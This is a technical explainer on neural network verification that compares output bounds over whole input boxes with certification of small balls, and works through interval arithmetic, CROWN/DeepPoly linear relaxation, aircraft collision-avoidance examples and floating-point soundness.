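# Bounding a neural network's output over a whole box of inputs, compared with certifying a small ball around one point

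## Boxes, balls and what an output bound guarantees

Neural network verification means proving what a trained network does on every input in some set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test shows only what the network does on the one input tested. Testing therefore cannot cover a set such as all speeds between 0 and 500 miles per hour, which has infinitely many members. The usual tool is an output bound, a number that the network's output cannot exceed, or cannot fall below, for any input in the set.

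Most work of this kind concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong label. The natural set to check is then a small ball around one image, and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) note in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that verification has concentrated on such regions. A network that advises a pilot, however, takes a handful of measurements (a distance, some angles, some speeds), each with a lower and an upper limit. The people responsible for it may want a guarantee for every combination of readings within those limits, which together form a box. The same formulas bound the output over the ball and over the box, but the resulting bounds differ in how tight they are and what they can prove.

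### Networks and sound bounds

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that takes a vector x, computes Wx + b using a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to the result. The activation function here is almost always the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its input z is the neuron's pre-activation. The last layer usually has no activation function, so the outputs can be positive or negative.

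Three neurons are enough to compute the larger of two numbers, as in this example from Bollig's notes: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms sum to x₂, and the first adds any amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂. If the ones and zeros are replaced with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, nobody can tell what the network computes by looking at it, but a bound still guarantees something about its output.

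Over a given set of inputs, a ReLU has no effect if its neuron's pre-activation is never negative, and it outputs zero throughout if the pre-activation is never positive. A neuron is unstable if its pre-activation can take either sign within the set. If no neuron is unstable, the network is a linear function plus a constant on that set, and its extremes are easy to find. Larger sets tend to make more neurons unstable.

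An upper bound U is sound over a set if f(x) ≤ U for every x in the set. If the true maximum is 2, then 2, 4 and 1,000 are all sound upper bounds, but 1.9 is not. The distance between the computed bound and the true extreme is called the relaxation gap. A large gap can prevent a proof, but it doesn't make the bound unsound. If the output is required to stay below 3, an upper bound of 2.5 proves that it does. A bound of 4 doesn't settle the matter, because the output might reach 3.5 or might never pass 2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call methods that can end with "unknown" in this way incomplete. A complete method continues until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an actual input that breaks the requirement.

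This soundness assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which may differ between the verifier and the network in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that standard bounding methods are therefore not sound in practice, even for a plain sum. Rounding every limit slightly outward covers the verifier's own rounding errors. *InTAct* (2025), a paper on training networks on one task after another, treats those errors as negligible, which is reasonable for a training method but less safe for a certificate with a thin margin.

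### Two questions for a bound

The standard example outside image recognition is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype made of 45 networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to an intruder aircraft, two angles, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can continue as it is.

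Two of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked use the same box of inputs and put different questions to it. The box holds the situations in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the pilot's own craft does at least 1,145. The first property requires that the "clear of conflict" score be at most 1,500 everywhere in the box. This is a range question, and one upper bound on one output can settle it. The second requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score of the five, which would make it the worst choice. This is a comparison question, and the size of the scores does not matter to it, only their order. The answers came out differently too: the first property held on 41 of the 45 networks, with four timeouts, and the second failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. (They later judged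 the failures acceptable, since the networks have a strong habit of repeating their previous advice.)

To show that one output, f₁, always exceeds another, f₂, it is enough to find a positive lower bound on the difference f₁ − f₂. The subtraction should come before the bounding. For example, if f₁ = x + 1 and f₂ = x for x between −1 and 1, bounding them separately gives [0, 2] and [−1, 1], which only shows that the difference is at least −1. Subtracting first shows that the difference is 1 everywhere. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) and *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) both subtract first. This adds almost no computation, because the last layer has one row of weights per output, and subtracting one row from another gives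 a network that computes the difference directly.

For an image classifier, the correct label must score higher than every other label at every point of the region, so it is enough to prove a positive lower bound on each difference in scores. The second aircraft property is harder to prove this way because it requires only that some other score exceed "clear of conflict" at each point, and which score does so may change across the box. Proving that a single advisory scores higher throughout the box would be enough, but such a proof may fail even though the property is true.

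### A ball is a box after rescaling

The ε-ball around a centre x₀ is the set of inputs within distance ε of x₀, and its shape depends on how one measures distance. It is round under Euclidean distance. The maximum norm measures distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate, so each coordinate can vary by up to ε independently of the others. The ball is then the set of x with x₀ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ + ε for every i, which is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

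A box, or hyper-rectangle, is the set of points x whose coordinates each lie between their own lower and upper limits, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ. The maximum-norm ball is the special case in which all sides have equal length. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) writes a box as |x − x₀| ≤ r, where r is a vector of half-widths, while the ball uses a single number ε in place of r.

Rescaling removes even that difference. Let c = (l + u)/2 be the centre of a box and r = (u − l)/2 its half-widths. Every point of the box has the form xᵢ = cᵢ + rᵢtᵢ with tᵢ between −1 and 1. Substitute this into the first layer, and

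Wx + b = W′t + b′,

where W′ is W with its i-th column multiplied by rᵢ, and b′ = Wc + b. The network with W′ and b′ in its first layer produces, as t ranges over the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, exactly the outputs that the original produces over the box. That cube is the maximum-norm ball of radius 1 around zero. So a program written for balls can handle any box after a small edit to the first layer.

The edit doesn't tighten the bounds for a large box, because it turns long sides into large first-layer weights. A typical ball and a typical box still differ in size, centre and shape. The centre matters because a data point has a known right answer, so it makes sense to require the same label throughout the ball. The midpoint of a range of speeds has no known right answer, so the requirement has to come from somewhere else, such as a safety threshold. Shape matters because inputs have units, and equal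 sides are meaningful only once somebody has chosen a scale for each input. In the aircraft networks, for example, an ε of 1 in the raw units would allow a change of one foot in distance and 57 degrees in angle.

Balls in other norms are not boxes. The smallest box that encloses a Euclidean ball of radius ε in n dimensions has corners at distance ε√n from the centre, or 28ε for an image of 784 pixels. A bound over this box is sound for the ball, but it covers many inputs outside the ball.

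### Three kinds of region, and the word "global"

Flinkow and colleagues draw the kinds of input region side by side. Most work on images puts a cube around each data point, with the same ε for every pixel. A box with unequal sides around each data point lets some features change more than others. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who can change features by these unequal amounts. A single box can also cover the whole input domain, meaning every input the network should ever receive, without reference to data points.

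Many regions used in practice fall between a small ball around one point and a box covering the whole domain. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a cube around an image with black pixels extends outside the domain. With ε = 0.1, clipping the cube gives a black pixel the interval [0, 0.1], so the region becomes a box with unequal sides and the image lies on its boundary. The box in the two aircraft properties is not built around a data point, but it covers only part of the domain. *NLP Verification* (2024) uses a language model to turn sentences into vectors, then puts boxes around whole clusters of them. For one collection of 3,400 sentences, each cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of 0.1 in 30 dimensions and therefore a volume of 10⁻³⁰. Fifty boxes around clusters of the same sentences have an average volume of about 10⁻¹⁶. A box of average size therefore has far more volume than all 3,400 cubes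 together, though most of what it contains need not correspond to any sentence.

The aircraft networks show the same disparity in physical units. The whole domain of one network covers distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, the full circle in both angles, speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself, and speeds from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Another of the properties concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. With speeds capped at the same 1,200, its box fills about one 40-millionth of the domain. Katz and colleagues proved that property on all 42 networks they tried. Their solver ran out of time on the one property that covered the whole domain, which was that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. They attributed the timeout to the particular network as well as to the size of the region.

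"Global" can mislead in this literature because its meaning varies between papers. Weng and colleagues use "global upper and lower bound" for the extremes of a linear function inside one ε-ball. Flinkow and colleagues call a property global if it does not refer to particular data points, even if it concerns only a small part of the domain. Katz and colleagues use "global adversarial robustness" for a statement about pairs of nearby inputs anywhere in the domain. From here on, a global bound is a bound on the output that holds over the whole input domain. A certified region is any set of inputs, large or small, on which someone has proved the property in question.

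### Interval arithmetic

Computing an output's true range would close the relaxation gap, but no efficient general method is known. Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear function. Katz and colleagues showed that any instance of the logic puzzle 3-SAT can be encoded in a ReLU network over a box, so deciding whether the output can reach a given value is NP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fills a gap in their proof. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete even with a single input and layers four neurons wide. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives a hardness result for networks with one hidden layer, and the result still holds when the weights are changed slightly at random.

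The cheapest sound alternative is interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation. It carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron from one layer to the next. Split the weight matrix into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, with zeros elsewhere. The pre-activations of the next layer then lie between

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l′, u′] into [max(l′, 0), max(u′, 0)], which the next layer uses as its input bounds. In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) proves that the same steps are sound for any activation function that never decreases.

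In terms of centres m and half-widths r, the weight step becomes m′ = Wm + b and r′ = |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each entry of W. Gowal and colleagues prefer this version because it takes two matrix multiplications instead of four, and they estimate that the whole bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. They start from x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε, while *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) starts from the limits of the whole input domain, but the computations are otherwise identical.

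Each step, taken alone, is exact for each neuron. Precision is lost between steps because the intervals record how far each neuron can go, but not which inputs take it there. A simple example from *InTAct* is x − x for x in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. Wang and colleagues give a small steering network with inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y, which lies in [11, 27], and x + y, which lies in [5, 11], and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 22], but reaching 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 for the first neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 for the second. The output is actually x + 2y, with range [6, 16], so the steering angle always stays below 20, but the computed interval is too wide to prove it.

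Interval arithmetic loses information through the formula r′ = |W|r, because contributions that would cancel in W can only add up in |W|. Geometrically, a layer turns a box into a slanted shape, and interval arithmetic encloses that shape in a new upright box, which also contains corners outside the shape, before the next layer slants it again. An unstable ReLU loses more information. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates how the interval allows every pairing of a pre-activation z with an output between 0 and the upper limit, including a negative z with a large output.

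A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the example from here on:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1.

The region [−1, 1]² is this network's whole input domain, and it is also the maximum-norm ball of radius 1 around the origin. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. Where x₁ ≥ |x₂|, both neurons are on, x₂ cancels, and f = 2x₁. Where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, both are off and f = 0. Everywhere else, exactly one is on and f = x₁ + |x₂|. Each expression stays between 0 and 2 on its part of the box, and f equals 2 along the edge x₁ = 1 and 0 at the origin, so the true range is [0, 2].

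Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for each pre-activation, [0, 2] after each ReLU, and [0, 4] for the sum. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is twice the true maximum. An output of 4 would need both x₁ + x₂ = 2, which happens only at the corner (1, 1), and x₁ − x₂ = 2, which happens only at (1, −1). Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same two sums without the ReLUs, where the total is 2x₁, and interval arithmetic again doubles the range, from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4]. So unstable neurons are not the only source of the loss. Much of it comes from replacing x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with numeric ranges too early. Linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines, can keep x₁ and x₂ in the expression until the end.

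## Deriving a closed-form bound over a box

Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines. Replacing the ReLUs with these lines bounds the output between two linear functions of the inputs, whose extremes over a box are easy to find. The resulting bound has a closed form, so a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions computes it without search or optimisation.

### One ReLU between two lines

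Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, with lower and upper limits l and u over the region. A stable neuron outputs z everywhere in the region if l ≥ 0, and 0 if u ≤ 0. A single line describes either case exactly, so a stable neuron adds no error. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, so its graph has a kink between l and u.

The best upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

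Any straight line above the ReLU must be at least as high as the ReLU at both of those ends, so it can't be lower than this one anywhere between them. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, because αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. A slope of 1 is exact for positive z and loose for negative z, while a slope of 0 is the reverse.

The upper line touches the ReLU at both ends and is furthest from it at the kink, z = 0, where the error is

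−lu/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, for example, the error is 1. The lower line's error is largest at the ends of the interval, where it is (1 − α)u on the right and α|l| on the left. These two errors are equal when α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, and both are then −lu/(u − l) again. The two parallel lines enclose the ReLU in a strip of constant height, and no other lower line has a smaller worst error. Weng and colleagues use this pair in their algorithm, Fast-Lin.

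Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It chooses α to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, rather than the worst error. That area is [(1 − α)u² + αl²]/2, which is linear in α, so the minimum is at one end of the range, α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if it is smaller. This choice can give a tighter bound. For example, the smallest value of ReLU(z) − z for z between −1 and 3 is 0. CROWN's slope of 1 gives the lower bound z − z = 0, which is exact. The parallel slope of 3/4 gives −z/4, which falls to −0.75, and a slope of 0 gives −z, which falls to −3.

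In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain why their system, DeepPoly, keeps only one lower line per neuron, which it picks by area, as CROWN does. If it kept both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, and used whichever was higher, a sum of two ReLUs would have four lower bounds, one for each combination of lines, and a sum of p ReLUs with positive weights would have 2ᵖ.

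Other activation functions need different lines, but the rest of the method stays the same. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped: they curve upward for negative z and downward for positive z. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, one line joins the ends of the curve and the other is a tangent. If the interval straddles zero, Zhang and colleagues start the upper line at the left end of the curve and tilt it until it just touches the curve on the right, which takes a short numerical search for each neuron. They draw the lower line the same way from the other end. Singh and colleagues avoid the search by giving both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. The lower line passes through the left end and the upper line through the right end. Both bounds hold because the curve is at least that steep everywhere in between. For tanh on [−1, 1], the slope is 0.42 and the two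 lines are 0.68 apart.

### Back-substitution

For a whole network, the lines have to go in one layer at a time, starting at the output. Let h be the vector of ReLU outputs of some layer, and suppose that

f(x) ≤ v·h + d

for every x in the region, where v is a row of coefficients and d is a number. At the start this is just the last layer of the network, with v its weights and d its bias, and the two sides are equal.

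Each hᵢ is ReLU(zᵢ). We replace it with its upper line if its coefficient vᵢ is positive and its lower line if vᵢ is negative, so that the replacement never decreases the right-hand side. The term vᵢhᵢ becomes vᵢ(sᵢzᵢ + tᵢ), where sᵢ and tᵢ are the slope and intercept of the chosen line. The intercept is −lᵢuᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) for the upper line of an unstable neuron and zero for every other line in use.

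The pre-activations are themselves linear in the outputs h′ of the layer before, since z = Wh′ + b. Substituting this gives a bound of the same form one layer further back, f(x) ≤ v′·h′ + d′, with

v′ = (v∘s)W and d′ = d + (v∘s)·b + v·t,

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Repeating the step until h′ is the input x leaves one linear function of x that lies above f over the whole region. For a lower bound the two lines swap roles: the lower line goes in for positive coefficients and the upper line for negative ones.

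The product (v∘s)W uses the signed weights, whereas the interval formula r′ = |W|r uses their absolute values. So if an input raises one neuron and lowers another, its two contributions to v′ can cancel.

The procedure also works for networks that are not simple chains. In a residual network, for instance, a layer's output feeds both the next layer and a later one. Back-substitution adds up the coefficients that come back to that output along each route. A program has to collect the coefficients from every route back to a node before it substitutes further, and it must count each bias only once.

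### Limits for every earlier layer

The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, which we have not yet derived. These are easy to compute for the first hidden layer, because its pre-activations are linear in the input. But for a deeper neuron, finding the extremes of z is as hard as finding the extremes of the network's output.

Weng and colleagues find limits for each hidden neuron by treating it as the output of a shorter network. They compute exact limits for the first layer and use them to draw that layer's lines. Back-substitution through those lines gives limits for the second layer, and so on to the output. Limits wider than the exact ones only make the lines looser, as long as z stays inside them. If it doesn't, the lines may cross the ReLU, and the final bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

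Carrying coefficients back through the network takes most of the computing time. For one row and m layers of n neurons, it takes about mn² multiplications, roughly as many as running the network once. But every hidden neuron needs its own row, so a layer at depth k takes about kn³ multiplications, and Zhang and colleagues put the total on the order of m²n³. The full calculation therefore takes on the order of mn times as much computation as a single run, or some 4,000 times as much for four layers of 1,024 neurons, compared with about twice as much for interval arithmetic.

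Several shortcuts save time but give less precise bounds. One, known as CROWN-IBP, computes all the hidden limits with interval arithmetic and back-substitutes only from the output. Another stops each back-substitution a few layers back and inserts numerical limits there. Tang describes all of these as settings of one algorithm, in which a number for each layer sets how many layers back the substitution goes. Setting every number to zero gives plain interval arithmetic, and going all the way back from every layer gives Fast-Lin or CROWN.

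If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron is stable, the neuron does not need tighter limits, because its line is already exact. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program that runs interval arithmetic first and skips the slower pass for such neurons. This tends to save less work as the region grows, because fewer neurons stay stable.

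### From a linear function to a number

Back-substitution ends with a function a·x + b. Concretisation is the last step, taking its maximum over the region. In a box each coordinate moves independently, so the maximum puts xᵢ at its upper limit where aᵢ is positive and at its lower limit where aᵢ is negative. With centre c and half-widths r,

max (a·x + b) = a·c + |a|·r + b,

where |a| holds the absolute values of the coefficients. The minimum has −|a|·r in place of +|a|·r. Suppose, for example, that the bound on an aircraft network's score came out as 0.001·distance − 2·angle + 5, for distances from 0 to 60,000 feet and angles from −3 to 3 radians. The centre contributes 30, the distance can add another 30, the angle can add 6, and the constant is 5, so the score is at most 71. Each input enters with its own half-width, and the mixture of units causes no difficulty.

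For the ball of radius ε around x₀ the formula is

max (a·x + b) = a·x₀ + ε‖a‖_q + b.

Distances in the ball are measured in the p-norm, and q is the exponent of the dual norm, given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual norm of a is the most the linear function can change when its input moves by one unit. For the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the formula matches the one for a box whose half-widths all equal ε. For Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of a. For the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, it is the largest absolute value of any coefficient. With a = (3, −4), the function can rise by at most 7ε, 5ε and 4ε under these three norms, in that order.

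The dual norm bounds the rise over a Euclidean ball directly, without first enclosing the ball in a box. This gives 5ε instead of the 7ε for the enclosing box. The same formula gives the limits of the hidden neurons, so the bounds are tighter at every layer.

This step takes little computation because the bounds on the activation functions are straight lines. Zhang and colleagues also tried enclosing activation functions between parabolas, which can fit more closely. But the maximum of a quadratic function over the region has no such simple formula, and the problem is generally not convex, so a search can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the highest. They had to restrict the choice of parabolas to keep the problem convex and then solve it step by step.

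The derivation does not require ε to be small. Unlike a tangent, which is accurate near one point but gives no guarantee further away, the lines around a ReLU are valid bounds over the whole interval [l, u], however long it is. Back-substitution relies only on the signs of the coefficients, and concretisation is exact for a box of any size. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear relaxation over an arbitrary box, with no data point in the definition. One of its examples checks a stability condition over every state of a two-dimensional system in which both coordinates run from −2 to 2. The expression to bound contains the controller, a model of the system and a third network that certifies stability, and back-substitution passes through all three.

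The size of the region still affects the bound, because l and u depend on it, and the lines and coefficients depend on l and u. The bound for a ball is therefore not proportional to ε, even though ε appears in the formula as a factor. Weng's and Zhang's groups both look for the largest radius around an image within which the label provably stays the same. Neither can solve for that radius directly, so they try a value of ε, recompute everything, and raise or lower ε until they have bracketed the radius. A box given in advance requires no search, so one pass gives the bound.

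### The running example

The example network is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², with true range [0, 2]. Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1. Both coefficients are positive, so both upper lines go into the upper bound:

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen in interval arithmetic. The bound's maximum over the box is 3. The remaining gap comes from the upper lines. For instance, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activations are 1, and each upper line gives 1.5 while the ReLU gives 1.

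Bounding each ReLU below by a line of slope α through the origin gives f ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁, which has a minimum of −2α over the box. If each lower line is parallel to the upper line, α = 1/2 and the lower bound is −1.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 2 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 4 |
| Parallel lines (slope 1/2) | −1 | 3 |
| Lower lines of slope 0 | 0 | 3 |
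| Lower lines of slope 1 | −2 | 3 |

Interval arithmetic gives a looser upper bound on the ReLU, while parallel lines give a looser lower bound. A sloping lower line is negative for negative z, falling as low as αl, although a ReLU's output is never negative. With slope 0, the values that replace the ReLU stay between 0 and u, so the linear bound is never looser than the interval bound. Slope 0 is not always the best choice, though, as ReLU(z) − z showed.

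In this example u and |l| are equal, so every slope gives the same area and the area rule doesn't determine which to use. Zhang and colleagues break the tie with slope 1, which gives a lower bound of −2, while Singh and colleagues use slope 0, which gives the exact answer, 0. The tie-break alone moves the bound by the whole width of the true range. This is part of the case for optimising the slopes, as later methods do, instead of fixing them by rule.

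In the meantime, intersecting the two intervals is a safeguard that takes little computation. Both calculations are sound, so the true range lies inside the overlap. Tang takes the larger of the two lower limits and the smaller of the two upper limits at every layer. Here, combining parallel lines with interval arithmetic gives [0, 3], which is as good as the result with slope 0.

The example network is also the start of a deeper one that Singh and colleagues work through. Its two ReLU outputs, h₁ and h₂, feed a second layer that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The deeper network's outputs are y₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + 1 and y₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

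We first find the limits of the second layer. The sum h₁ + h₂ is the function already bounded, with limits 0 and 3, so its ReLU is stable and can be removed. With the limits −1 and 3 from parallel lines, it would have looked unstable. In h₁ − h₂ the coefficient of h₂ is negative, so we get the upper bound by using the upper line for h₁ and the lower line, 0, for h₂. This gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. By symmetry the lower limit is −2, so this neuron is unstable, and its upper line is (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 1.

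Now y₁ can go back through both layers:

y₁ ≤ (h₁ + h₂) + (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 2 = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2 ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4.

The linear upper bound has a maximum of 5.5 over the box. The network's true maximum is 5, at the corner (1, 1), and interval arithmetic gives a bound of 7. Half of h₂ cancels before a line replaces it, so only the remaining half introduces error.

Singh and colleagues want to prove that y₁ exceeds y₂ for every input in the box. The separate ranges, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so they don't prove it. Back-substituting the difference y₁ − y₂ = h₁ + h₂ + 1 gives the range [1, 4], which proves the claim because its lower bound is positive.

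### From Fast-Lin to Luna

These formulas were developed within about a year. Fast-Lin uses parallel lines for speed. Because the lines have the same slope, the upper and lower bounds have identical coefficients, and one back-substitution serves for both. Weng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure in 2018 using a different method. Wong and Kolter wrote the relaxed problem as a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, and then bounded it through its dual, a companion problem in which any allowed solution gives a valid bound.

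Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin's certified radius, the largest ε it could prove safe, with those of slower methods. On a handwritten-digit network with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309 in the maximum norm. Solving the linear programs raised this only to 0.0319, while the complete solver Reluplex found the exact value, 0.0777. The closed form therefore loses little compared with solving the linear programs, and most of the gap to the exact radius comes from the relaxation itself. Fast-Lin ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

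CROWN separated the two slopes, which let it handle sigmoid and tanh as well but required two back-substitutions instead of one. On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues raised the average certified radius from 0.00823 to 0.00997, a gain of 21 per cent, while the time per image rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds on one processor core. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, the gain was 26 per cent, again for roughly twice the time. These results are averages over 100 images for balls with a radius of a hundredth of a unit or less, so they can't be used to compare the two methods over a large box.

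DeepPoly came out of program analysis, where researchers had long used intervals and linear inequalities to prove properties of software. Singh and colleagues describe the input region as one interval per coordinate, so the method applies naturally to a box, but they tested it on images. On a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepPoly proved more cases than Fast-Lin and ran faster at every ε they tried. Their largest network had 88,500 hidden neurons. Later authors generally treat CROWN and DeepPoly as the same method.

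Current tools are still built on that method. The Python library auto_LiRPA implements it with optimised slopes and supplies the bounds for alpha,beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two performers in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's international competition. Luna is a new C++ implementation, which makes it easier to build into verifiers written in other languages. Given a network and a box, it returns interval bounds, CROWN bounds or bounds with optimised slopes.

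LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition, with optimised slopes in both. On ordinary processors, Luna's bounds were tighter on average in five sets, equal in four and slightly looser in two. On the aircraft collision networks, the output intervals had an average width of 867 for Luna and 883 for auto_LiRPA, and Luna took 1.4 seconds on average while auto_LiRPA took 6.2. One would expect a difference of about two per cent in width between two programs that evaluate the same formulas. The programs differ mainly in speed, which doesn't by itself shrink the relaxation gap on a large box.

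### Rounding error

These inequalities hold for real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking floating-point networks, states the standard model: each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. Adding 1,000 numbers one after another can therefore produce an error of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of their absolute values. This error is usually tiny next to the relaxation gap, but it grows with the size of the numbers. A single operation on a distance of 60,000 feet, fed in without rescaling, can produce an error of about 0.004.

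The verifier's own rounding errors are easier to handle. DeepPoly rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, and it replaces each coefficient in back-substitution with a narrow interval that contains the true value. The coefficient's sign normally determines whether to substitute the neuron's upper or lower line. If the interval contains both positive and negative values, Singh and colleagues instead use the neuron's numerical limits for that term.

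Many tools skip these precautions. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees hold only up to rounding, as do those of comparable verifiers. Directed rounding is slow on ordinary processors, and PyTorch, which many verifiers use to run on graphics processors, does not offer it. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), Tsao and Talbot tested several verifiers on nine problems from a set designed to expose wrong answers. With the usual preliminary search for counterexamples switched off, alpha,beta-CROWN declared two unsafe networks safe, as did the graphics-processor version of PyRAT. The version of PyRAT with directed rounding made no mistakes, but it settled only one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to rounding, but nine problems is a small sample, and one can't tell from a wrong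 verdict alone whether rounding or some other fault in the program caused it.

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly bounds the network in real arithmetic, but deployed networks run in floating point, and their outputs can fall outside that bound. Take the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order makes no rounding error and reports the interval [1, 1], which is sound in real arithmetic but excludes the 0 that a deployed network using the first order outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that this can happen whenever the order of additions in deployment is unknown or can vary, as it often does on parallel hardware. CROWN and DeepPoly are also vulnerable, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

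According to the same paper, the problem disappears if the deployed network always performs its operations in one known order, with known precision and rounding. Interval arithmetic that follows this order step by step then bounds the actual output. A small controller on dedicated hardware may well meet that condition. Back-substitution follows the network's order less easily, because it multiplies weight matrices together before any input arrives, which the network never does. A linear bound therefore needs a separate allowance for the network's rounding. For example, one could prove that a score stays below 1,499 when the requirement is 1,500, but would still have to show that an allowance of 1 is large enough. *TAO* describes carrying rounding-error bounds through a whole deep network as impractical, so it bounds the error of each operation separately.

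## How the bound loosens as the region grows

A larger region loosens a linear bound because more neurons become unstable and each unstable neuron adds a larger error. On a large box, the relaxation gap can exceed the output's whole true range, while rounding usually shifts the bound very little.

### The error at a single neuron

Let z₀ be a neuron's pre-activation at the centre of the region, and let r be the half-width of its range, so that l = z₀ − r and u = z₀ + r. In the first hidden layer, r is the sum of the inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For an unstable neuron, one with r > |z₀|, the upper line's error at the kink, −lu/(u − l), then becomes (r − z₀)(r + z₀)/(2r). A stable neuron has no error, so in general

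error = max(0, (r² − z₀²)/(2r)).

For z₀ = 1, the error is 0 up to r = 1, then 0.095 at r = 1.1, 0.75 at r = 2 and 5.45 at r = 11. Multiplying the half-width by ten, from 1.1 to 11, multiplies the error by 57. The error of an unstable neuron equals r/2 − z₀²/(2r). The second term shrinks as r grows, so the error approaches r/2, which is the error for every r when z₀ = 0.

For a network with one hidden layer, these errors limit the gap between the whole bound and the network's true maximum. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studies the linear program that keeps both lower lines of every ReLU. If the relaxed network and the real one reach their maximum at the same input, the gap is at most the sum of the errors of the neurons with positive output weights, each multiplied by that neuron's weight.

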